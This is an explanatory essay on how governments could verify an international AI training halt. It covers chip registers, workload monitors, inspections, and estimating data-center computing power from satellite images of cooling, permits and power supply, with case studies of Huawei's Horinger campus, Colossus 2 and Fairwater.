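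Even a count of the chips at a site can be wrong. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men with smuggling servers to China. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, reports that they allegedly filled a warehouse in Southeast Asia with thousands of dummy servers after shipping the real ones away. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded one of the men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies, which later fooled an audit by the US Commerce Department. A government could use the same trick to hide the transfer of chips from a declared hall to a secret one. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors test that the machines work, look for tampered labels, and check the identity of their hosts, since one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant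 from a law firm. If a few smugglers could deceive the Commerce Department, a government with an intelligence service could presumably do better, so an inspection that finds nothing wrong should reduce suspicion but not end it.

### When a government refuses

This approach fails if the rival keeps inspectors out, as North Korea did for six months. A great power would be harder to pressure or win over with incentives. Defenders of the middle position reply that a refusal is evidence of a violation, because a government with nothing to hide would let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can count as a sign of a real violation, and that an agreement could also make refusal a procedural violation.

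A refusal to allow inspection is weaker evidence of a violation than it seems, though. In November 1998 North Korea was refusing access to a suspected reactor site that turned out to be empty, and the price it set for access suggests that it was bargaining. Soviet governments resisted on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls this a stumbling block to arms control. A large data center may hold military work or a company's most valuable model, and even a government that was keeping to the halt would want to keep a rival away from both. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, counts the tradeoff between transparency and security among the basic difficulties of checking any AI agreement.

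How much a refusal reveals therefore depends on what an honest owner would want to protect. If a government bars inspectors from a military computing center, its rival learns very little. Barring them from a half-built commercial hall with no chips in it is much more suspicious, although Kumchang-ri is a reason for caution even in that case. Refusals would be more informative if inspectors asked for less. Baker and colleagues think that declaring who owns which chips is less sensitive than declaring what the chips compute, since competitors would want to steal models and algorithms. An inspector could count chips under escort, following the practice of escorted inspections in nuclear arms control, and examine the logs only if the count was wrong. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes limiting inspections to the largest clusters.

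AI Frontiers disagrees, arguing that the secrets are not worth protecting because a determined state can steal them anyway, by hacking or bribing staff. That argument seems unlikely to persuade either government. Officials who know spies get some of their companies' secrets still have reason not to hand over the rest, and Washington was tightening China's access to chips as recently as November.

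The other way is to agree on access before any dispute. Washington had no agreed right to enter Kumchang-ri, so its team went "on an exceptional basis at the invitation" of North Korea. MIRI's draft would require access within 24 hours of a challenge, with at most 20 challenges a year against each party. A government that missed the deadline would be in breach whatever its reasons, so nobody would have to work out what the refusal meant. The deadline matters as much as the right of entry, because six months of bargaining would be long enough for a dozen training runs the size of Grok 4's at a site like Abilene.

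Military sites remain the hardest case. A government might well refuse to sign a halt that opened them to foreign inspectors, but exempting them would give a cheat an obvious place to train models. The pause that Baker and colleagues describe would partly solve this, since a government could switch off a disputed hall while the two sides argued over access, losing money but revealing no secrets. That might work for a commercial site, but few governments would switch off computers that their armed forces were using.

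## The case for judging chips and workloads instead of buildings

Under the third position, a new data center on the rival's territory is neither a breach nor a reason to inspect. A training halt limits the FLOP a state may use on a model, and a state can put up buildings without using any, or break the limit in halls it built years earlier. Supporters of this view want each government to ignore construction and find out where the rival's chips are and what they are computing.

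Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI make this argument in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, under the heading "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers". They start from distributed training, in which several sites share one run over long-distance links. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide it. Twenty such clusters would match the computing power xAI used for Grok 4. They expect a cheating state to accept a 30 percent penalty for splitting the run. Even then, at the chip speeds behind MIRI's draft agreement, the twenty clusters could finish a Grok 4-sized run in under three months. The state would not have to build anything, because many existing data centers have enough power.

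They also point out that most data centers have nothing to do with AI. In 2024 AI used less than a fifth of the electricity that data centers consumed. The share must be higher now, but under a rule about buildings, inspectors would still be sent to hundreds of sites without AI chips, some of them running classified government networks. The inspectors would be looking for AI chips anyway, and chips are easier to track from the start because fewer than 20 factories make the ones that matter.

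According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who had earlier estimated the number of large data centers worldwide, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number, type and power draw of the chips are hard to determine from them. An analyst needs those quantities to work out whether a site could have exceeded a FLOP limit. Chip type matters a great deal because Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that work per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a hall of chips three years newer would do about four times the work on the same electricity.

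FAS concedes that satellites cannot see chips but says they are valuable for confirming what a builder has built and for broad estimates of capacity. Both sides can be right, because a satellite image can show that a site exists and is too big to ignore even if it cannot show whether the site has 50,000 chips or 200,000. Heim and Pilz's objection is a reason not to use satellites to measure compliance with a FLOP limit, but it does not justify disregarding what the images do show.

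Chip records account for more AI chips than pictures of buildings do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares two efforts by Epoch AI to account for the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Its catalog of data centers, which relies on satellite images, permits and company documents, covers 15 percent of them. The other effort traced 78 percent to the companies that own them. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of chip records, because the catalog covers only the largest and most visible sites, and knowing who owns a chip is different from knowing where it is.

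### A register of chips

A register would start at the factory, where the manufacturer would record each chip's serial number. Every owner would then report when it installed, moved, sold or scrapped the chip. Each government could add up the rival's registered chips and ask to see them.

MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report describes two ways to check the entries. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips, examine them for tampering and leave cameras behind. These inspections could start almost immediately because they need no new technology. Alternatively, chips could report their own location by answering signals from servers in several known places. The delay in each answer would limit how far away the chip could be. However, a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's private key, a secret number that proves its identity, and have another machine answer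 in its place. MIRI says that current chips are not designed to prevent this.

Small errors in a register would matter. If a worldwide register missed 1 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data, about 200,000 would be unaccounted for, twice as many as Grok 4 needed even if they were no better than H100s. Chips already sold would be the hardest to account for, since nobody registered them at the factory. Governments can demand sales records that Epoch AI never saw, but matching records might not prove the chips are there, since the dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly matched their paperwork.

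### Devices that monitor the work

A register does not show what the chips compute. Kimpson (2026) tested whether a simple sensor could, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He used a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a power cable and senses the current without cutting into it, to record a GPU's supply current over 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. He then fitted a statistical model to only the idle and inference recordings, which represented permitted work, so that it flagged anything else. An inspector using this method does not have to guess in advance how the operator will cheat.

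The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In one disguise, the chip switched between declared inference and secret training, and the monitor caught all 188 such episodes, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if every chip in a 100,000-chip site had its own sensor and behaved the same way, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A working system would have to combine the signals or require stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

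The more serious weakness is the reference recording. If the operator secretly runs training while the inspector is recording "permitted" work, the model learns that training is normal and can then miss hidden training. Scher and Thiergart anticipated this in their version of the idea. They would give an inspector temporary access to the operator's code to confirm that the reference work is what the operator says it is, and again whenever the work changes substantially. They admit that the inspector might still struggle to be sure of seeing the true code. So even a sensor that works from outside the chip depends on an inspector having had access at the right time.

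Another device would sit on the network. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a hall into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and links of only one megabit a second between them. In their example, groups train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B together, and each group sends out corrections to all 405 billion of the model's numbers about every six seconds, which comes to 131 gigabytes a second. A group doing inference takes in about 85 kilobytes of text a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. The limit of one megabit, or 125 kilobytes, a second leaves room for that text, but it would slow joint training about a hundredfold even if developers had found ways to cut the traffic by a factor of 10,000.

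Inspectors could check such a limit by looking at the switches, without seeing any code or data. But loading the model through the slow link would take about 75 days, so the equipment would have to open a fast link periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator might also connect the groups by hidden radio, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave the details to later work.

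### Checking samples of the work

Ben Harack, Robert Trager and their colleagues propose a fuller system in *Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It combines narrow-purpose verification hardware inside each data center with a separate data center that both governments have checked and trust. The trusted center would run its checks without revealing either side's secrets.

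Such a facility could repeat samples of the rival's work, as MIRI describes. The operator logs every job its chips perform. The other government picks some jobs at random, and the facility runs them again from the same inputs. If the results do not match, the log is false. Suppose a site like Abilene spends nine days of the year on a forbidden run and logs it as inference, so that about one entry in 40 is false. Re-running 100 randomly chosen entries of equal size would catch at least one false entry about 92 percent of the time, and re-running 200 would do so more than 99 percent of the time.

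Sampling can't catch work that the operator leaves out of the log. Inspectors would also have to compare the total logged work with what the chips could have done, to see whether enough capacity is left over for a violation. This comparison is never exact. Training programs often repeat steps to save memory, so an operator could honestly declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, as Scher and Thiergart note. A dishonest operator could give the same explanation to hide five runs at MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

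Cryptography might eventually replace some of the re-running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system a company could use to commit to one model and then prove mathematically that each response came from it. Anthropic says such proofs could be one of the tools for checking compliance with AI pacing requirements. They would show that the logged responses are genuine, but would not account for chips that produced no responses.

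Checks of this kind suit a halt that forbids all training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between confirming that chips do only inference on permitted models and confirming that training stays under a FLOP limit. The second is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. Lui warns against relying mainly on the easier check, which many in the field now favor. The warning applies to MIRI's draft, which permits small training runs without approval and would need the harder check to distinguish those runs from pieces of a large one.

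### How ready the tools are

Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that developers could produce a usable way of accounting for computation within a year, and sensors trained on supervised reference recordings within two. They gave one to six years for a mutually trusted data center, intended for testing models as well as checking training. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, judges in his overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools "aren't ready to deploy today". Harack and colleagues rated rules on data-center computation as impossible to verify in 2025, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

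Five years may be too long an estimate for a less ambitious agreement, such as a halt that exempted military work and set a high FLOP limit. The Oxford report deliberately assumes that distributed training works almost as well as training in one place, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover military and intelligence uses of AI.

The effort so far is small. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, published by TIME in August, Perrigo (2026) described a small group of engineers working on the technology. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by FAR.AI, which organized the meeting with the Center for AI Safety, reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to compare methods that included analog sensors, re-running and cryptographic proofs. There is at least interest in both China and the West. In *US-China Verification of Frontier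 AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western authors, discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and call for more testing and for research on verification that both countries can trust.

### Inspectors in place of instruments

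The main objection to judging only chips and workloads is that, for several years at least, a government that ignored construction would be ignoring much of what it could see. If the two governments signed a halt this month, Washington could photograph Chinese building sites the same day, but it would have no sensors on Chinese power cables, no joint facility, and no right to install either. David (in Somerville) expects that governments agreeing to a pause now would probably have to switch off their data centers, check on each other with inspectors and satellites, and wait for the new verification tools before reopening. A shutdown would be easier to check because chips can't compute without power, but it would also end the ordinary computing that this position is meant to leave alone.

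Supporters can reply that human inspectors can do much of the work until the instruments exist. Inspectors can already count chips, read logs and interview staff, and they could enforce a crude version of the network limit by checking which cables connect the racks. They could not watch every chip all the time, or check thousands of jobs without seeing commercial secrets. Relying on inspectors would also take more political will, because a government would have to tolerate more intrusion from them than from a sealed sensor.

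The reply works, but it brings the third position close to the middle one, because inspectors need to know where to go. A register would give them the locations of only the chips that the rival had declared. Until a government can track chips from the factory, a large hall with a new substation and no entry in the register is one of the few clues to undeclared chips that it can gather without help. Scher and colleagues expect other methods to identify sites that might hold AI chips, which people must then visit to confirm whether the chips are there and how many. Scher and Thiergart themselves conclude that an agreement would probably benefit from monitoring construction as well as chips.

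The two positions agree that a breach is either something the chips do or a failure to declare them, and that a building by itself is neither. They differ over how long construction should prompt questions. If both governments could track every chip from the factory and meter its work, a new data hall would matter no more than a new warehouse, because any chips that arrived there would already be monitored. But Harack and colleagues' five years of serious effort is long enough for a state that needs 18 to 30 months to build a large data center to finish two or three, one after another, before the meters are ready.

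## How much computing power can be read from cooling, power lines and heat

Until governments can meter each other's chips, they will have to estimate a rival's computing power from outside. The estimate is necessary under all three views on construction. A rule against large sites requires a measure of size, inspectors need to know which halls to visit first, and a government that cares only about chips still wants to know how many a hall could hold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes one way to make the estimate, in enough detail that outsiders can check its steps against permits and company filings.

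### From fans to chips

The method relies on heat, because more computers need more cooling equipment. Analysts first confirm that a building is a data center by checking that it has cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a building of the same size with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

Analysts next work out what kind of cooling the site uses. A cooling tower has a few fans, each several meters across. An air-cooled chiller is a long box with many small fans, and each unit at Abilene has 24. Telling the two apart and counting their fans requires images with pixels 30 centimeters across or smaller. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-meter pixels, which can show land clearing and new roofs but not individual fans.

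The analysts then count the units and measure the fans or the floor space that each unit takes up. Epoch AI fitted equations to the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products, so that these measurements give the heat one unit can remove. Two formulas turn that into electrical power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

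The cooling overhead accounts for heat that does not come from the computers, such as heat from power supplies and lights. Peak PUE is the overhead factor when the site draws the most power. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From the number and size of the fans, the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute equal one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat removal. The permitted capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or 212 MW, within 1 percent of the model's estimate from the photograph.

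That match confirms only that fans can be used to estimate heat removal. Cooling capacity should fall between a site's IT power and its facility power. Google's facility power is 1.2 times its IT power, so towers that can remove 210 MW would suggest at least 175 MW of computers. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, its record of the site, lists only 79 MW of IT power per building. Google may have installed spare towers, sized them for the hottest days or left room for more machines. Visible cooling is therefore better evidence of how much computing a building could support than of how much it runs now. A government watching a rival would mostly want to know the maximum, because a site cannot keep running chips that it cannot cool.

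Two more formulas lead from power to computing capacity:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking hardware that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74, so a 1,000-watt chip needs 1,740 watts of IT power. The last number in the second formula is the peak speed of an H100 on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use. Nvidia advertises twice that speed, but only for calculations in which the chip can skip a large share of zeros.

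Photographs of a roof don't show which chips are under it, so Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of which chips each company has bought, assuming that a chip enters service about three months after its sale. For example, it would assume that a Microsoft building that opened in the spring of 2025 holds Nvidia's B200, and that a Google building from early 2026 holds a mix of two generations of Google's own chips. When a company has disclosed its chips, analysts can calculate the power from the chips instead of the cooling. Epoch AI trusts this method more but can seldom use it.

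### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Researchers using the same method in China have far fewer documents to work with. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Buildings in the south and west zones have many cooling towers and chillers on their roofs. In the north zone, one building has three towers and a few small chillers, and the analysts couldn't make out any cooling at the building next to it. AI servers tend to draw more than ten times the industry average power for the same amount of space, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the north zone probably holds ordinary computers and left it out.

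An analyst who estimated power from floor area would have missed this. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) fills gaps in its data with a statistical model that uses a building's square footage and climate, because floor area and power are highly correlated among American sites. A similar model would estimate about the same power per building for Horinger's north and south zones.

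That left four buildings, two in the south and two in the west, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like condensed water vapor above a cooling tower, which forms only when the tower is shedding heat. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts". A satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning blade appears in a different place in each color.

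Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated record of the site, shows how analysts used these clues. They judged the first building operational in June 2025 because its fans were blurred. In March 2026 the second building had its cooling towers, but there was no vapor and a crane still stood over it. They did not judge it operational until May, when its fans were blurred and cars were parked outside. The third was running by August 18. The fourth looked finished, but a local government announcement put its completion filing around September 23, and Epoch AI expects it to open in late December.

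Turning fans are evidence that a building is operating, but not of how much computing power it is using. Epoch AI estimates that 170 MW of IT power is now in use, counting only the three running buildings and assuming that about 76 percent of their racks are occupied. That rate was reported for the surrounding development zone, and no image could confirm it. If Huawei had filled every rack, the three buildings would hold almost a third more computing power than estimated.

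To identify the chips at Horinger, Cottier and Bye used Huawei's estimated sales and assumed a four-month lag between sale and installation. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have used about 11 percent of all 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026, which seems plausible for one of the largest AI sites in China.

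The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom. This range hardly matters for a halt as strict as MIRI's draft, which would make governments declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, because even the lowest estimate is more than 2,000 times that threshold. It would matter a good deal under a halt that let each country keep a fixed amount of computing power, because the same photographs could support claims that Beijing was well under its cap or well over it.

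The assumption that Horinger uses Huawei chips could cause the largest error in the estimate. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceX's site of that name, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW of IT power. That is nearly 1,200 per megawatt, compared with fewer than 500 at Horinger, because the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2 do much more work per watt than Huawei's. If Horinger's three running buildings held those Nvidia chips, their 170 MW would power about 200,000 H100-equivalents, far above the top of the interval. The assumption is fair at Horinger because Huawei has strong reasons to use its own chips in its own data centers. It would be weaker at a site owned by a Chinese cloud company that could also get Nvidia chips, legally or from smugglers.

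### How far off the estimates can be

Product specifications suggest that a unit's real cooling capacity could be between half and twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on operating conditions. In practice the errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other number to compare with, such as a power estimate from a chip count, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that number.

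The 77-to-118 range makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after seeing those comparison figures, which reduced the largest error. A further analysis suggests that 80 percent of the model's IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If Epoch AI estimated a site at 200 MW, there would be a one-in-five chance that the true value was outside the range of about 140 to 280 MW. Any uncertainty about the chips adds to this.

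The worst published mistake came from misidentifying the cooling equipment. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has large round fans, and Epoch AI's analysts used their model for evaporative cooling towers to estimate its power at 1.5 GW, too much for a building of that size. They later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which do not evaporate water and remove much less heat for the same size of fan. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes a closed loop that carries water through cooling fins on each side of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, blow air over the fins. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the building 369 MW, about a quarter of the first estimate.

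Epoch AI's analysts caught this error because the number was absurd. They might never have noticed an error of 50 percent, because the result would have looked reasonable. A planning figure from MISO, which runs the electricity grid in much of the Midwest, could also have seemed to confirm the wrong estimate. MISO was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, which is nearly the same number, but it describes Microsoft's planned demand in the town, where more buildings are going up. Epoch AI says the MISO figure does not fully fit its own estimates either.

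Several independent sources protect against errors like this better than a single clever model does. For Abilene, Epoch AI collected six estimates of facility power, some from reports of the site's power and others from its cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

### Elon Musk's gigawatt

Analysts used cooling capacity to check a company's claim about Colossus 2, xAI's data center near Memphis. In January 2026 Elon Musk presented it as the first AI data center to run at one gigawatt, with 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported on Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images, which found that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI said this was too little to run all the chips at full power even in winter, when cold air makes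 cooling easier. At the roughly 2.2 kW of IT power per chip that SpaceX's later figures imply, 350 MW would support about 160,000 chips.

In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers at the site, enough to cool about 200 MW. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, had counted 119 on August 22 in *xAI's Colossus 2* and also estimated 200 MW, which it thought would support roughly 110,000 chips. SpaceX's S-1, the filing for its public share sale, later described a first cluster of approximately 110,000 chips drawing 210 MW. Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to be the power of the AI servers alone, and multiplies it by its IT overhead factor of 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power.

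Epoch AI estimates that the site was still at 239 MW when Musk made the claim, with more cooling under construction. It reached 490 MW in April and 946 MW by June 15. The S-1 gives the firmest number for June. The cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW of IT power, 10 percent below the filing's figure, and the gas turbines suggested about 900 MW, 5 percent below it.

Claims like Musk's are ambiguous partly because people use "a gigawatt" for different measures of power. In June, Colossus 2 had about 830 MW of AI server power and 946 MW of IT power. If facility power was 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, it was between 1.1 and 1.3 GW. Someone could therefore truthfully have said that the site was above or below a gigawatt, depending on the measure. If a halt capped power without specifying the measure, a builder could choose the one that gave the smallest number.

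The analysts did worse at predicting when new capacity would arrive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast in November that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026. By January the forecast had moved to May, and the site passed 1 GW between early April and mid-June. Images are more useful for estimating how much equipment is on a site today than for predicting how quickly its owner will add more.

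### Before the cooling arrives

These estimates all depend on counting cooling units, which builders install late. The Federation of American Scientists puts cooling equipment and substations seventh among its eight stages of construction, just before commissioning. So for most of construction, a rival can see roughly how big a hall will be but cannot use Epoch AI's formulas.

Before a data center's roof goes on, satellites can photograph the floor, and the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builder has planned. FAS thinks analysts might use such images to predict how many racks the finished hall will hold. Satellites can't take these images once the roof is on, so a government that expects a halt might want to start collecting them now and later compare the planned rows with what the rival declares.

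FAS followed Khazna's site at Ajman, where the company is building 20 data halls of 5 MW each, from the first clearing to the roof. Khazna's announcements were partly right. It said on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed the outline of the site and freshly disturbed earth. But it also said the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Images suggest that the foundations were still unfinished in April 2025, when Khazna reported the "steel structures" complete, that the steel was only nearing completion in August, and that the roof was well advanced in November. By then Khazna had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

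FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Even so, while the company was still announcing progress, an analyst with only free and low-cost images could tell that the site was very unlikely to open by September as originally scheduled, because its foundations were unfinished in April.

Analysts use the same reasoning to estimate when data centers in China will open. In August 2026 a sixth building was under construction in Horinger's south zone. Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028, because earlier buildings there took roughly two years and a similar one at Huawei's Wuhu campus took about 550 days. Epoch AI also relies on reports that the building can hold 100,000 AI chips, and assumes these will be Huawei's next model. Construction can go faster than such estimates suggest. Colossus 2's builders started with an existing warehouse and had the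 first 200 MW of cooling in place within six months.

### What thermal images add

An analyst can see vapor and blurred fans only if the weather and the moment are right. Thermal cameras detect heat directly by recording the infrared light that warm surfaces give off. Their images used to be too coarse for single buildings, but SatNews (2026) reports that the British company SatVu put its HotSat-2 satellite into commercial service on June 29. The satellite can take images by day and night with pixels 3.5 meters wide and record up to 60 seconds of thermal video. An analyst can tell one bank of cooling units from the next at that resolution, although a single fan at Omaha would cover little more than one pixel.

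Thermal satellite images could be most useful for showing when a data center starts working. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's images can show a site going live days or weeks before any announcement, and which units in an electrical yard are carrying load. These are a vendor's claims, since SatVu sells the images to investors. Its best public example is an oil refinery, not a data center. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) says that its HotSat-2 satellite photographed activity at a Cuban refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced the first products refined there from domestic crude.

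HotSat-2 can show that one bank of chillers is warmer than its neighbor, but converting its thermal images into megawatts is much harder. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that a satellite needs two infrared channels, near 11 and 12 micrometers, to measure the true temperature of the sea surface. The difference between the two readings shows how much the moisture in the air has absorbed. HotSat-2 records shorter wavelengths, between about 3.7 and 5 micrometers, and satellites with the right pair of channels have much coarser pixels. Even an exact temperature would not show how much heat a cooling tower removes, since much of that heat leaves in the evaporated water.

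Thermal images can help show whether a data center is running, but they can also mislead. *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026), published by SynMax, a company that sells such surveys, describes a drone flight over the site on August 20. Parts of the large fan array beside one hall were distinctly warm and others were close to air temperature, so SynMax concluded that the hall was running at partial load. Near midday, though, the sun also warms roofs and concrete, which makes the machinery stand out less. A second hall, which Microsoft had declared operational, gave no strong signal. Its cooling units sit along the sides, where an overhead camera sees little of them, so an analyst with only the thermal image might have marked the hall as empty.

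SynMax lists those two halls at 114 MW together, but Epoch AI gives 369 MW for Fairwater's first building. The figures may cover different parts of the campus or different kinds of power. Even with drones, satellite images and Microsoft's own announcements, SynMax and Epoch AI published numbers for the first phase of one American site that differ by a factor of three, so a government should be wary of accusing a rival over a smaller discrepancy.

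Clouds block infrared as well as visible light, so a thermal satellite will also miss some days. SatVu plans ten or more satellites over the next two to three years, which it says would allow up to 20 observations a day of important sites. With that many observations, an analyst could follow a site's heat from hour to hour, and clouds would be less of a problem.

### Substations, utilities and permits

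A substation's capacity limits how much grid power a site can draw, but an analyst usually needs one substation of known capacity to estimate another's from its size. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had published a map giving one planned substation a capacity of 150 MW. FAS found a third substation of roughly the same size in a later image and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's announcement that it expected to deliver an additional 150 MW there in the fall of 2025. The cooling estimate for the site was less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW around a published figure of 300 MW.

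Grid data also omit electricity that a data center gets from its own power plants. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that Colossus 2 has no utility power. Its electricity comes from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where satellite images showed an estimated 59 turbines with about 1.3 GW of capacity in mid-May 2026. A government that watched its rival's grid load but not its power plants could miss the largest AI data center in the world. In this case the turbines are as visible as chillers, and a Mississippi regulator had issued an air permit for 41 permanent units, though xAI had not yet installed any of them.

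American air permits are among the best sources for planned capacity. Diesel generators pollute, so a developer has to tell the regulator how many it will install and how large they are. Epoch AI notes that the generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though less often at the largest AI sites, where backup power may cover only part of the load. Applications for gas turbines can include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Analysts can use these documents to learn about halls before construction starts, but plans change and permits go out of date.

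Little of this exists for a Chinese site. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, and the last column shows what analysts have used for Horinger.

| Evidence | What it adds | American sites | Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resolution photographs | cooling units, stage of construction, moving fans | yes | yes |
| Thermal satellite images | which buildings and cooling banks are warm | available | available, but not used in the estimate |
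| Thermal drone flights | the same in more detail | yes, at Fairwater | would need Chinese permission |
| Air permits | generators, turbines, sometimes blueprints | often online | none cited |
| Grid operators and utilities | planned load, substation capacity | often public | none cited |
| Company statements | chip numbers and power | SpaceX's S-1 | server types and performance |
| Local government notices | dates of completion | yes | one completion filing |
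| Estimates of chip sales | likely chip type | yes | yes |

Chinese substations are also harder to assess from satellite images, because many are inside plain rectangular buildings with only the cables visible. China's grid companies are state-owned, so even if Beijing published load figures during a halt, Washington would be relying on the government it was trying to check. American intelligence agencies have better satellites than Epoch AI can hire, as well as other sources, so they can presumably narrow some of these ranges, but it is not public by how much.

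Chinese analysts can read an American company's chip count in a securities filing and check it against permits and photographs, while American analysts have to infer Huawei's chip count from sales estimates. Washington would therefore gain more than Beijing from an agreement to exchange a few facts about each large site, such as the chip type, the number of chips and the size of the power connection. Chip type would be the most useful, because analysts can use satellite images to check how much power a site needs but not which chips it runs. If Beijing declared 105,000 Ascend 910C chips at Horinger and enough cooling for twice the power those chips need later appeared on the same roofs, analysts would have a specific discrepancy to ask about.

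## What outside observers miss

Epoch AI's analysts could estimate the computing power at Horinger because they knew where the site was. A government checking whether a rival is observing a halt would also have to find sites that are not on any list, and public researchers have so far located only about half of the world's AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimates that its catalog of data centers covered 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. In November 2025 the figure was 15 percent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Most of the missing sites are probably not secret, since the catalog concentrates on the United States and leaves out nearly all sites that opened before 2024. Epoch AI also often misses sites under 100 MW, and thinks that together they could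 hold significant computing power. Some bigger sites are hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard data centers, for example, have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips.

Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips exist worldwide either. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in how it subtracted Oracle's chips, according to its *Changelog*. The error had inflated its estimate by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent.

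Even famous machines can be missing from public data. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected records of 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that these held only 10 to 20 percent of the capacity then in existence. Coverage was better for the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, but the dataset still lacked about half of them, even though their developers were not evading any treaty.

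### Finding a site and watching one

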